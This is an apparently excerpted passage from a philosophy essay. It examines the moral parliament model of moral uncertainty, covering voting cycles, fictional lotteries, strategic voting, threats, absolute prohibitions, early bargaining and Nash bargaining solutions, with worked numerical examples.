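If C scored only 5 under both theories, maximising expected choiceworthiness would never recommend it, whatever the weights. Newberry and Ord say that some versions of the parliament could choose it, and they count this in the parliament's favour. But each side would lose 5 for every vote it moved to C and gain only 4 for every vote the other side moved in return. Delegates who judge a lottery by its average result would refuse that deal, so the parliament could choose C only if its delegates were averse to risk.

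Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss a donor who can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in this position want to split the money. Under the bargaining model they examine, a split can be the best choice, but a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one cause counts as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donation would be just as happy to toss the coin.

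Deals also depend on delegates keeping their promises. Once the contractualists have moved their votes to C, a utilitarian who goes back to voting for A improves the result by her own theory's standards. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, describe the same problem among real voters. If everyone votes strategically, simple lottery methods give each faction's favourite option a chance equal to the faction's share of voters, and the compromise has no chance of winning. They propose a ballot that makes each voter's support conditional. A rating of 13 for an option means "I approve of this if fewer than 13 per cent of voters don't", so nobody has to give up their favourite unless enough others do the same.

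### Going round in circles

The parliament's decisions can contradict one another. Newberry and Ord show this with three theories that have a third of the delegates each and rank three options as follows:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | best | worst | second |
| Option B | second | best | worst |
| Option C | worst | second | best |

Theories 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A wins that vote with two thirds of the vote. Theories 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and Theories 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The parliament thus prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

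Someone who followed these verdicts could lose money for nothing. Starting with B, they might pay £1 to swap it for A, another £1 to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. They would then have B again and £3 less, which no theory recommends. Maximising expected choiceworthiness with fixed scores can't produce such a cycle, because an option that scores higher than another ranks above it in every comparison.

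Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, and they note that choosing the option most likely to be permissible has the same defect. Changing the voting rule is unlikely to fix it completely. Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting system that doesn't involve chance and meets two modest requirements must let one voter dictate the result. The requirements are that the system respects unanimous preferences and that its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what voters think of a third. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* considers random voting as a way around this result but warns that it has serious problems of its own.

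Newberry and Ord also suggest that inconsistency may be almost unavoidable for any approach that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that, under ordinary factual uncertainty, every approach is either too reckless, too timid, or inconsistent in this way.

### One decision at a time, or everything at once

Voting on each decision separately can also lead to a combination of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available combination. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die and, separately, whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has a credence of 0.5 in total utilitarianism and 0.5 in common-sense morality. On total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping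 the homeless. On common-sense morality, killing one is much worse than letting two die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. The scores below give the utilitarian verdict first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If the parliament considers the decisions separately, the delegates split equally on each. Two fair lotteries then give each of the four combinations a 25 per cent chance, and the average score is 0 by both theories. If the parliament considers the decisions together, the utilitarians can give way on killing and the common-sense delegates on the money. Jenny then lets two people die and donates to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 by both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same pattern using the Nash solution, a standard formula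 for predicting or recommending a bargain.

So it seems better to settle as much as possible in one session. Newberry and Ord think that a single session covering every decision in a person's life would eliminate the problem of bad sequences. But that session would be so hopelessly complicated that it would give little practical guidance. Thirty yes-or-no decisions can be combined in more than a billion ways, and the person would have to foresee the decisions before the delegates could discuss them. Considering decisions separately is manageable, but the delegates then miss opportunities to trade.

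Newberry and Ord rely on common sense and would convene the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and reasonably clear options. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't remove the problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that in their own model the answer depends on an arbitrary choice about how to divide up the decisions. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this if all the theories agree that the issues are separate. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively think the bargaining approach is worse than at least one version of that rule, although they don't consider the matter settled.

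A bargain over the long-term future would be close to the single enormous session. This would help delegates trade, since they could give up a great deal in one galaxy to get what they wanted in another. But they would also have to decide what their theories require in situations nobody has yet encountered.

### When the seats belong to groups

Newberry and Ord designed their parliament for one person's doubts. If the seats belong to groups in a society instead, the procedure can look the same, but the seats mean something different. Kira gives Animal Welfare 10 delegates because she thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and she should take some away if she hears a good argument against it. A group that makes up 10 per cent of a population doesn't obviously lose its claim to 10 seats when a philosopher refutes its view.

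Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two ways of dealing with disagreement that this example mixes together. An epistemic solution treats people's opinions as evidence about what is true. A compromise solution treats them as competing positions and looks for a fair or acceptable outcome. In Robinson's case of Emma and Fred, Emma believes they ought to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred denies that they have this duty. You could ask how likely Emma is to be right, or look for an arrangement that is fair to both. Robinson thinks it isn't obvious which approach moral disagreement calls for, and argues that the choice is best understood as a question about moral risk.

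Organisers can assign seats in proportion to the number of people who find each theory most likely, or in proportion to everyone's combined credence in it. The choice makes a large difference for a theory that no one finds most likely. Suppose 1,000 people each have a credence of 0.8 in common-sense morality and 0.2 in total utilitarianism. Utilitarianism gets no seats under the first method and 20 out of 100 under the second.

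Some of the assumptions Newberry and Ord make about imaginary delegates would also fail for real ones. Real delegates would eventually notice if the lottery never took place, and they might misrepresent their preferences to get a better result. Newberry and Ord say they can rule out such misrepresentation by stipulation when the delegates are imaginary.

When Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions, methods that used a real lottery left voters less satisfied on average than majority voting did. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0 for the least preferred option to 100 per cent for the favourite. Four common majority methods averaged around 67 per cent. The two methods they recommend, which use chance but reward compromise, averaged 61 per cent, and drawing one ballot at random averaged 57 per cent. Most of the simulated voters typically preferred the results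 of majority voting. But under one of the majority methods, the gap in satisfaction between the average voter and the worst-off voter was usually at least seven times as large as the average loss from switching to conditional ballots.

Heitzig and Simmons point out that lotteries are fair because luck evens out over many decisions. A couple might reasonably toss a coin to decide where to eat, but few would toss one to decide who rules the household for life. A bargain over the long-term future happens once, so a group that lost the lottery might never get another chance.

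The parties could reduce this risk by dividing resources instead of chances. Heitzig and Simmons suggest that their methods could also allocate a budget or the seats in a legislature. If the methods were applied to galaxies, a group with 7 per cent of the votes could get 7 per cent of the galaxies, whereas a lottery would give it a 7 per cent chance of controlling them all. But some questions are harder to divide. If one group wants to ban a certain kind of digital mind everywhere and another wants to create it somewhere, giving each group its own galaxies gives the second group what it wants and denies the first its ban.

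## How a moral theory's delegate should behave

Kira's parliament chooses lentil curry partly because Newberry and Ord have her delegates negotiate in the false belief that a lottery will decide the winner. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. If the delegates knew this, they might choose a different dinner even with the same distribution of seats. The result could also change if delegates were free to lie, make threats, or give way on something their theory absolutely forbids.

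### A lottery that never takes place

The false belief lets Newberry and Ord keep a lottery's incentive to compromise without its risk of a terrible draw. In 2014, members of the online forum LessWrong tried to work out the parliament's details together in a discussion titled *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. It includes an objection to the false belief, apparently made by a commenter called Harras on Bostrom's original blog post. Suppose ten theories have 9 seats each in a parliament of 100. They all think a town badly needs a hospital, but each slightly prefers a different site. An eleventh theory has the other 10 seats, and its delegates want no hospital, an outcome the other 90 abhor.

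Delegates who believe the lottery will decide the outcome see a 10 per cent chance of no hospital, however the 90 divide their votes among the sites. The 90 gain almost nothing by agreeing on one site, so they all vote for their favourites. Each site gets 9 votes, and "no hospital" wins with 10.

| What the delegates expect | How the votes are really counted | Chance of no hospital |
|---|---|---|
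| A lottery | A lottery | 10 per cent |
| Most votes wins | Most votes wins | Close to zero, if the 90 agree on a site |
| A lottery | Most votes wins | 100 per cent |

In this case the deception does worse than either honest procedure. It also brings back a flaw that the parliament was supposed to fix, in which a view with 90 per cent of the credence loses because that credence is split among ten versions. The fix depended on the ninety delegates voting the same way, and here they agree only roughly.

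The bad result requires that none of the ten opponents trade away their votes. The 90 would gladly trade for those votes, since they think each one is worth a percentage point. If even one opponent traded her vote to the supporters of one site, that site would lead by 10 to 9 and the town would get its hospital. So the objection is strongest when the minority has nothing else to gain, or when its delegates refuse to trade at all.

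Contributors to the LessWrong discussion suggested several repairs. If the parliament voted on two options at a time, "no hospital" would lose to any site by 90 to 10, but a series of two-way votes can cycle without producing an overall winner. Approval voting, in which delegates can support as many options as they like, would let the 90 back all ten sites. But if delegates thought an option's chance was its share of all approvals, a faction could gain by proposing many near-copies of its favourite. Another contributor suggested dropping the least popular option in each round and making the delegates forget the earlier rounds, so that every vote looks like the only one. The opponents of the hospital would then lose in the final round at the latest. However, the delegates would have to remember their promises while forgetting how they had voted.

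When the parliament has only one decision to make, a minority that cares intensely about it has nothing to trade, as in Greaves's example of the 10 per cent who think eating meat is seriously wrong. One suggestion is a second deception, in which the organiser adds dummy motions that will never take effect. The opponents of meat would trade their votes on these for votes on meat. This makes the result depend more on the stakes, but it cheats the majority's delegates, who give up real votes and get nothing for them.

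Imaginary delegates can't complain that they are wrong about how the votes count. But a theory's delegate is supposed to get the best deal she can by her theory's standards, and she can't do that with a mistaken view of the voting rule. Real delegates would have to choose between a real lottery, which risks a disastrous draw, and a real vote count, which risks a majority that ignores everyone else.

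### Lying and voting strategically

If the 90 supporters of the hospital knew that the option with the most votes would win, they could save it by voting strategically. Most of them would vote for a site that wasn't their favourite, because a vote for their favourite would be wasted. Requiring everyone to vote sincerely would bring back the bad result, even if all the delegates were fully informed.

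It is also very hard to design a vote in which voters never gain from voting strategically. Newberry and Ord mention the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It shows that any voting rule with at least three possible outcomes and no element of chance either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards a voter for misstating her preferences. A parliament that counts votes openly therefore can't rely on the voting rule alone to make its delegates vote honestly.

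The theorem does not apply to lotteries. Under proportional chances voting, a delegate in a parliament of 100 adds 1 percentage point to the chance of the option she picks. If she has made no deals, she does best to pick her real favourite. Delegates who falsely believe in a lottery therefore have no reason to vote strategically, even though only strategic voting could have saved the hospital.

Bargaining gives delegates a different reason to mislead. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion imagined scoring each delegate's support for a motion from 0 to 1, and argued that rational delegates would report only 0 or 1. A delegate whose true support is 0.45 gets more in return for moving to 1 if she claims to have started at 0. If everyone does this, every issue looks extremely important, and nobody can tell how much a delegate gives up by making a concession. The contributor expected that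 all trades would then be one vote for one vote, and that each delegate would give up everything except her most important issue.

Another contributor suggested, as Newberry and Ord later did, stipulating that the imaginary delegates are honest. This would allow more varied trades. For example, a delegate whose votes matter little to others could offer three of them for one vote that matters a great deal to her, and the other side could check that the exchange made sense.

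Requiring all delegates to be honest also protects moral theories that forbid lying. A faithful delegate for such a theory presumably shouldn't lie while bargaining, but total utilitarianism permits a lie that would produce more wellbeing. Without a common rule, the utilitarian delegate could exaggerate while the other told the truth, and the theory that forbids lying would lose influence because its delegate was honest.

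But honesty has disadvantages even when every delegate is honest. A delegate who admits that she would accept almost any compromise may well get the worst one. If she reveals which outcomes are worst according to her theory, the others learn what to threaten her with. A sensible rule might forbid false statements about a theory but let its delegate stay silent about the least she would accept. It would also permit strategic votes, which mislead nobody if all the delegates know the rules. Outside an imaginary parliament, someone would have to enforce the rule, which is difficult when a theory is unclear about how much its verdicts matter.

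### Threats

The parliament of 70 utilitarians and 30 contractualists in the previous section shows why a delegate might want to make threats. Without a deal, the utilitarians vote for A and the contractualists for B, and an honest compromise is slightly better for both. Suppose there is also an option D, which scores 0 for the utilitarians and −100 for the contractualists. The utilitarians announce that 10 of them will vote for D unless all the contractualists vote for A.

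| | Average utilitarian score | Average contractualist score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Honest compromise | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Contractualists give in | 10 | 1 |
| Utilitarians carry out the threat | 6.3 | −6.4 |

Carrying out the threat would leave the utilitarians 1 point worse off and the contractualists about 10. If the contractualists believe the threat, they do better to give in, and the utilitarians gain far more than they would from any honest deal. Nobody in the parliament wants D, and it affects the bargain only because the contractualists hate it.

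In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that threats like this could undo the gains from moral trade. In their example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can demand his resources by threatening to mistreat a great many animals. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

Even rare threats could do great damage if somebody carries them out. On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, and some bad things may also take far fewer resources to produce. Suppose that 99 per cent of all resources go to things worth 1 point per percentage point on some view, and 1 per cent goes to executed threats that subtract 100 points in total. The sum is 99 − 100 = −1, so the view's holders would prefer an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with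 the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

Bostrom wanted to stipulate that the imaginary delegates don't use blackmail, but he admitted that he hadn't fully specified what this meant. One difficulty is telling a threat from ordinary hard bargaining. A delegate might say, "I'll vote against your hospital unless you vote for my school." She is offering a trade if she opposed the hospital anyway, but making a threat if she had no objection to it until she saw how much others wanted it. This depends on what she would have done otherwise, which, as Ord noted about counterfactual trust, other people often can't find out.

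The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment reposted to the LessWrong discussion, thought the parliament's main problem was getting its delegates not to negotiate quite like real agents. He asked whether some form of negotiation would match the right answer exactly rather than awkwardly approximate it. Another contributor suggested replacing the delegates' clever bargaining with a fixed procedure that determines which deals each delegate accepts. Delegates bound by it would never invent a threat, but whoever wrote the procedure would have already decided what a fair deal looks like, and the negotiation would contribute little to the outcome.

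A more modest approach is to settle in advance what happens if talks fail. One contributor proposed that the disagreement point should be a lottery among the theories' favourite options, weighted by credence. This was meant to make the bargaining problem well defined, but the lottery would also make many threats pointless. The utilitarians couldn't move 10 votes to D if talks broke down, because their votes would automatically go to A. The contractualists would keep their 3.7 and could ignore the threat. The proposal's weakness is that somebody must know each theory's favourite option, and a delegate could try to pretend that hers is D.

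The default is harder to set in a bargain between real groups. If Alice controls a galaxy, she decides what happens there when talks fail. The parties could sign a treaty against threats, but those who expected to gain from making threats might demand concessions before signing, which would itself be extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. They say they haven't looked deeply into the subject, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make them more likely.

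Bob could also adopt a policy of never giving in, hoping that nobody would then bother to threaten him. This might work if Alice believed him. But if she didn't, the animals would suffer because he refused to give in. The same risk arises with any delegate of an absent party, who can easily stand firm because she won't suffer the consequences herself.

### Theories with absolute prohibitions

Delegates for most of the theories so far can judge any deal by whether it improves the total of good and bad results. A theory that absolutely forbids something is harder to represent. Suppose Kira's parliament has to plan five dinners. The 40 Human Welfare delegates want pork pie every night, and the other 60 delegates oppose it. For Human Welfare, having the pie instead of the next best dish is worth 10 on Kira's birthday and 1 on each other night.

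Without a deal, the chance of pie is 40 per cent each night, so Kira would eat it twice on average. Human Welfare's delegates then offer to oppose the pie on the four nights after Kira's birthday if the 20 No Pork delegates support it on her birthday. The chance of pie rises to 60 per cent on her birthday and falls to zero on the other nights. Human Welfare's expected gain rises from 0.4 × 10 + 4 × 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 to 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the expected number of pork dinners falls from 2 to 0.6.

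Under No Pork, Kira must never eat pork, but she doesn't have to minimise anything. If the theory's delegates accepted the deal, they would make one forbidden meal more likely. A delegate who instead wanted Kira to eat as little pork as possible would accept at once.

The same problem comes up with lying in the LessWrong discussion. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong won't tell one lie even to avoid being forced to tell ten later. Ordinary scores can't easily capture this, because if every lie lowers the score by the same finite amount, one lie is better than ten. One contributor suggested making a single lie infinitely bad and ten lies infinitely worse. Those scores reflect how seriously the person takes lying, but a delegate using them would still tell one lie to avoid telling ten, which the person's rule forbids.

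Another suggestion was to vote on complete plans, scoring a plan 1 if it contains no violations and 0 otherwise. Assuming a separate lottery each night, Kira's chance of a week with no pork is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, without the deal and 40 per cent with it, so a delegate using these scores would accept. But she would also stop caring after the first slice of pie, since the week would already score 0 and four more pies couldn't lower that, which seems like a bad reading of a rule against pork.

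A third contributor imagined delegates who always vote for the one right option and never bargain. They would certainly not betray No Pork, and nobody could gain by threatening them. But nobody would offer them anything either, so Kira would probably eat more pork. And if the theory had more than half the seats, its delegates would win every vote decided by plurality.

A delegate could follow a rule between these extremes and never vote for anything her theory forbids, but otherwise trade votes freely. No Pork's delegates could then trade their votes on charities for votes against the pie, but they would have to refuse the birthday deal, even though it would more than halve the amount of pork Kira eats.

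A delegate also needs to know whose violations count. Many duties are *agent-relative*, meaning they give each person a special responsibility for her own conduct. If "Don't keep servants" were such a duty, it would require a group to keep no servants itself, but not to minimise servitude elsewhere. Under an *agent-neutral* version, the group would have to give other people's servants the same weight as its own.

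Suppose a group thinks it is wrong to build digital minds who enjoy servitude. Its neighbours plan to build them in nine galaxies, but offer not to if the group builds some in one of its own. A delegate with an agent-neutral brief should probably accept, because the deal would prevent servitude in nine galaxies at the expense of allowing it in one. A delegate with an agent-relative brief should refuse, because her group would have to build such minds itself. If the neighbours instead offered the group extra resources to stop objecting to their plans, the second delegate could accept without breaking her rule, but the first would be trading away something she cared about.

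An agent-neutral delegate is also much easier to threaten. Alice could threaten to build servile minds unless the group gave up a galaxy, but the threat would work only on a delegate who counted those minds as a loss even though Alice built them.

Few moral theories are purely agent-relative, since most include some duty to prevent harm to others. An agent-relative delegate in Kira's parliament is concerned with Kira's conduct. But if a theory's seats in a larger bargain come from the partial credence of millions of people, none of whom fully holds it, it is unclear whose conduct counts as the theory's own. One answer is that everyone who signs the final contract shares responsibility for what it permits. If so, even an agent-relative delegate would have reason to object to her neighbours' plans.

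### Bargaining before the facts are in

Delegates can often make better deals if they negotiate before they know exactly what they will have to decide. In the LessWrong discussion, one contributor proposed that they bargain behind a veil of ignorance and agree in advance what to do in every situation that might arise. Another argued that bargaining late leads to the kind of circular preferences described in the previous section, because delegates who meet only to choose between two known options have nothing to trade.

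Early agreements could also protect delegates from losing their seats. Participants in two workshops on AI imagined an AI system that gets its values from a parliament of value systems and is about to build a more powerful successor. A majority could vote for a successor that represents only the majority. The participants tried various voting rules and found none that reliably prevented this. A contributor to the discussion pointed out that delegates who didn't yet know who would be in the majority would have reason to ban such votes. But he thought some would refuse to agree to a ban if they expected a chance to exclude the others first.

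Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, took the argument for bargaining early further in 2014. He asked whether delegates should bargain before they learn how much the universe can hold, and whether our universe might then turn out too small for its future to matter.

Suppose a parliament has 50 total utilitarians and 50 common-sense delegates, and the universe is equally likely to be small or large. For the utilitarians, full control of the parliament's decisions is worth 1 in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one, because the large one has room for 1,000 times as much wellbeing. For the common-sense delegates, who care mainly about people living now, full control is worth 1 in either. Partial control is worth a proportional amount. If the delegates wait until they know the universe's size, each side gets half the control. If they bargain before they know, the utilitarians can give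 up all their control in the small universe in return for 80 per cent of the total control in the large one.

| | Utilitarian control if small | Utilitarian control if large | Average by utilitarian standards | Average by common-sense standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain after learning the size | 50% | 50% | 250.25 | 0.5 |
| Bargain before learning the size | 0% | 80% | 400 | 0.6 |

Both sides do better on average by bargaining before they know the size of the universe. But if astronomers then discover that it is small, someone who is still 50 per cent confident in total utilitarianism must act as though they rejected it. The discovery is no evidence against utilitarianism, but its delegates had already traded away their votes in a small universe.

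People don't usually imagine a moral parliament before they learn about cosmology, so no such deal takes place. Dai asked whether they should act as if it had. If they refuse, they follow a plan that is worse on average by both theories' standards. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the same fault in Jenny's separate decisions about killing and charity. But an imagined parliament has no natural starting time. Someone who once thought the universe might be infinite could always imagine an earlier session, when different facts were unknown, and each starting point could leave today's theories with different amounts of influence. A bargain between real groups avoids this problem because it begins when the talks begin and binds only those who took part or were represented.

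A real bargain would still allow extreme trades. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the universe is a million times larger than it appears. For a total utilitarian, the expected stakes in that huge universe are 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, compared with about 1 in the universe we almost certainly inhabit. A total utilitarian delegate would therefore trade nearly all her influence in the smaller universe for more influence in the larger one. She would be following the theory correctly, but would almost certainly leave it with hardly any say over the actual future. The people who gave total utilitarianism its seats might reasonably feel unrepresented. They could instruct the delegate to keep a minimum share of control in every universe they consider likely, though a strict total utilitarian would never choose that restriction.

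## How a representative's claims become bargaining power

In most of the bargains so far, several deals would have left every side better off than no deal, and the parliament's rules didn't determine which one the delegates would reach. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula that picks one. The formula uses each party's score for every possible outcome, including the disagreement point, and the version that suits moral theories also uses a weight for each party. An absent party can't supply its own scores, so what it gets depends on how its delegate describes it.

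### Multiplying the gains

A party's gain from a deal is its score for the deal minus its score for the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution considers only deals that leave nobody worse off than disagreement, and picks the one with the highest product of gains. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* compares a deal that gives two parties gains of 4 each with one that gives them 2 and 6. The gains add up to 8 in both deals, but 4 × 4 = 16 and 2 × 6 = 12, so the Nash solution picks the more equal deal.

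Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions:

- It never passes over a deal that would help somebody and hurt nobody.
- It treats parties in identical positions identically.
- Its choice doesn't change when somebody removes an option it wouldn't have picked.
- Its choice doesn't change when a party multiplies all its scores by the same positive number.

The last condition is the main reason to use this method for moral theories, which have no common scale. A delegate who multiplies all her scores by a thousand also multiplies every product by a thousand, so the same deal wins and she gains nothing by insisting that everything matters enormously.

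Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it:

(gain of theory 1)^w₁ × (gain of theory 2)^w₂ × …

With these weights, the result doesn't depend on how finely we divide the theories. If we split a theory with weight 0.9 into two identical halves, each with weight 0.45 and the same gain x, together they contribute x^0.45 × x^0.45 = x^0.9, the same as the original theory.

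### Near and Far

Suppose two views called Near and Far are bargaining over the universe. Near has a weight of 0.9 and places 0.95 of all value on the local region and 0.05 on distant space. Far has a weight of 0.1 and places 0.01 on the local region and 0.99 on distant space. Each view scores 1 if it gets everything and 0 if it gets nothing, and half a region is worth half as much as the whole.

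If the talks fail, a lottery gives everything to one side, and each side's chance of winning equals its weight. Near has a 90 per cent chance of scoring 1, so the expected score from disagreement is 0.9 for Near and 0.1 for Far.

Near should get the whole local region, because Far hardly wants it. Let s be the fraction of distant space that goes to Far. Near then scores 1 − 0.05s and Far scores 0.99s, so the solution maximises

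(0.1 − 0.05s)^0.9 × (0.99s − 0.1)^0.1

Far gains only if s is above 0.1 / 0.99 ≈ 0.101. Near would gain from any deal with s below 0.1 / 0.05 = 2, which is twice as much distant space as there is. Since each side's score changes at a constant rate, the product peaks at a weighted average of these two limits, with Near's weight on the lower one:

s = 0.9 × 0.101 + 0.1 × 2 ≈ 0.29

Far therefore gets about 29 per cent of distant space. Its score rises from 0.1 to 0.288, and Near's rises from 0.9 to about 0.985.

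Now suppose nobody gets anything if the talks fail. Far's lower limit falls to 0, and Near's upper limit rises to 1 / 0.05 = 20. The weighted average is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than all of distant space, so Far gets all of it. The weights and values are the same as before, but Near now needs a deal much more. The most it could gain from one rises from 0.1 under the lottery to 1, so giving up distant space takes away only a twentieth of that gain instead of half.

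### Choosing the disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider both of these disagreement points. They call the lottery the "random dictator". Their "anti-utopia" point gives each theory the lowest score it assigns to any option. That score is zero for both Near and Far, since either could lose everything to the other. They also consider points fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. Since theories in one person's head have no real default, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt look for whichever point makes the formula produce sensible recommendations.

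The anti-utopia point can give strange advice if it includes options that nobody would choose. In one of their examples, a grant-maker called Abdullah is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has four applications:

| | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
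| Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories, so options can be ranked by the unweighted product of their gains over each theory's lowest score. Without the migraine research, the lowest score is 10 on the all-species theory and 0 on the other. Eradicating the disease wins with a product of (15 − 10) × (9 − 0) = 45, while the product for the cash is zero. With the migraine research, the lowest all-species score falls to −50, and the cash wins by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585. The all-species theory now does worse because somebody proposed torturing rats, even though Abdullah was never going to fund the proposal.

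In a real bargain, a party could propose horrible options for this purpose, much like the threats in the previous section. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the lowest scores only from options that can't be improved for one theory without becoming worse for another. This excludes the migraine research.

The disagreement point can outweigh even a very large difference in credence. Suppose one theory has 99 per cent of the credence, another has 1 per cent, and there are only two options. For the larger theory, conceding is 1 point worse than winning, and a breakdown is 100 points worse than conceding. For the smaller theory, a breakdown is no worse than losing. The formula then selects the smaller theory's preferred option outright, because the larger theory has what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call a very weak bargaining position.

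Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less negative about bargaining in the 2024 published version of their paper than in their 2019 draft. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote them as concluding that bargaining isn't obviously superior to maximising expected choiceworthiness but "neither is it clearly inferior".

### A marketplace of theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a different disagreement point, based on ownership. Each theory's delegate starts with a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and spends it as they like unless they make a deal. In their example, Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60 per cent credence in the first theory and 40 per cent in the second, and that on each theory, the charity it favours is five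 times as good per dollar as the other. If those values are comparable across the theories, maximising expected choiceworthiness sends all the money to deworming. In this marketplace, neither delegate has anything to offer the other, so Jane gives 60 per cent to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think many people would find this split right, and note that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy appears to divide its money in a similar way. They acknowledge that their theory "builds in" proportional splitting as the default, so its recommendation of a split for Jane isn't independent evidence for splitting. Their stronger argument is that the theory also explains when people should abandon the split.

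In another case, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is seriously wrong. The first theory favours funding a fertility programme and the second a contraception programme. If she gives half her money to each, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. Giving it all to malaria nets is worth 3 on both. The product of the gains is then 3 × 3 = 9, which no other division of the money exceeds, so the delegates agree on malaria nets.

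For choices that can't be split, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest either holding a real lottery weighted by credence or, as Newberry and Ord do, choosing the option that such a lottery would be most likely to select. With a real lottery, someone with 10 per cent credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

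In the Near and Far example, owning 90 per cent of everything is worth 0.9 to Near and owning 10 per cent is worth 0.1 to Far, as under the lottery. But Kaczmarek and colleagues, unlike Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, use the formula without weights. They call this difference unimportant for their purposes, but it greatly increases Far's share. The limits of 0.101 and 2 now count equally and average about 1.05, so Far gets all of distant space instead of 29 per cent.

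Under the unweighted formula, the outcome also depends again on how finely people divide theories. If Near split into two identical theories with a delegate each, the product would count Near's gain twice, and Far would get about 73 per cent of distant space. Near's supporters would therefore have a reason to keep dividing their view into more versions.

### Reporting the wrong values

A delegate can't gain by multiplying all her scores by the same number, but she can gain by changing their proportions. Suppose Near's delegate falsely reports that Near places 0.80 of all value on the local region and 0.20 on distant space. Under the lottery, the largest amount of distant space that Near would apparently give up falls from 2 to 0.1 / 0.20 = 0.5. Far's part becomes 0.9 × 0.101 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14.

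| If talks fail | Near's report | Far's part of distant space | Near's true score | Far's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery by weight | True | 29% | 0.985 | 0.288 |
| Lottery by weight | False | 14% | 0.993 | 0.140 |
| Nothing for anyone | True | 100% | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| Nothing for anyone | False | 50% | 0.975 | 0.495 |

Under either disagreement point, Near's lie cuts Far's share of distant space by about half. Under the lottery, it adds less than 0.01 to Near's score and takes almost 0.15 from Far's. A rule of honesty would forbid the lie, but enforcing the rule would require someone to detect it. Even if its delegate represented it perfectly, Far could still lose half its distant space if nobody checked what Near really cared about.

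Far's own delegate could do even more damage. Suppose she assumes that Far, like her, cares mainly about what is nearby, and reports 0.99 for the local region and 0.01 for distant space. Far now seems to value the local region even more than Near does. Under the lottery, and with an honest report from Near, the formula gives Far about 10 per cent of the local region and no distant space. Far gains slightly from the talks according to its reported values, but according to its real values it scores about 0.001, a hundredth of what it could expect if the talks had failed. The formula guarantees that no party ends up worse off than if the talks had failed, but only as measured by the values its delegate reports.

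Some mistakes help the party. If Far's delegate reported 0.50 and 0.50, Far would seem to need more distant space to be satisfied, and it would get 38 per cent. But a party loses if its delegate overstates its willingness to give something up. If Near is the absent party and its delegate rounds its interest in distant space down from 0.05 to 0.01, Near loses all of distant space instead of 29 per cent of it. A delegate who is unsure of her party's values therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much the party minds each concession.

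Delegates also have reasons to resist investigation. In *Wheeling and dealing*, an earlier and less formal account of bargaining between theories, Plant (2022) imagines a philanthropist with credences of 40 and 60 per cent in two theories, who expects that studying more moral philosophy would move both credences to 50 per cent. Since the theories receive resources in proportion to credence, the first theory's delegate would gain from the studying and the second's would lose. Neither delegate would care whether the philanthropist learned something true. Near's delegate would have the same kind of reason to oppose an audit of Near's values.

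### Parties with nothing to withhold

Near and Far had a lottery to fall back on, which assumes that somebody would hold it and hand over the universe if Far won. Suppose instead that Near already controls all of space and would keep it if the talks failed. Disagreement is then worth 1 to Near and 0 to Far. Any deal that gave Far something would make Near worse off, so Far gets nothing, even if its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* accepts this as a general feature of compromise bargains, which it describes as "necessarily weighted by power".

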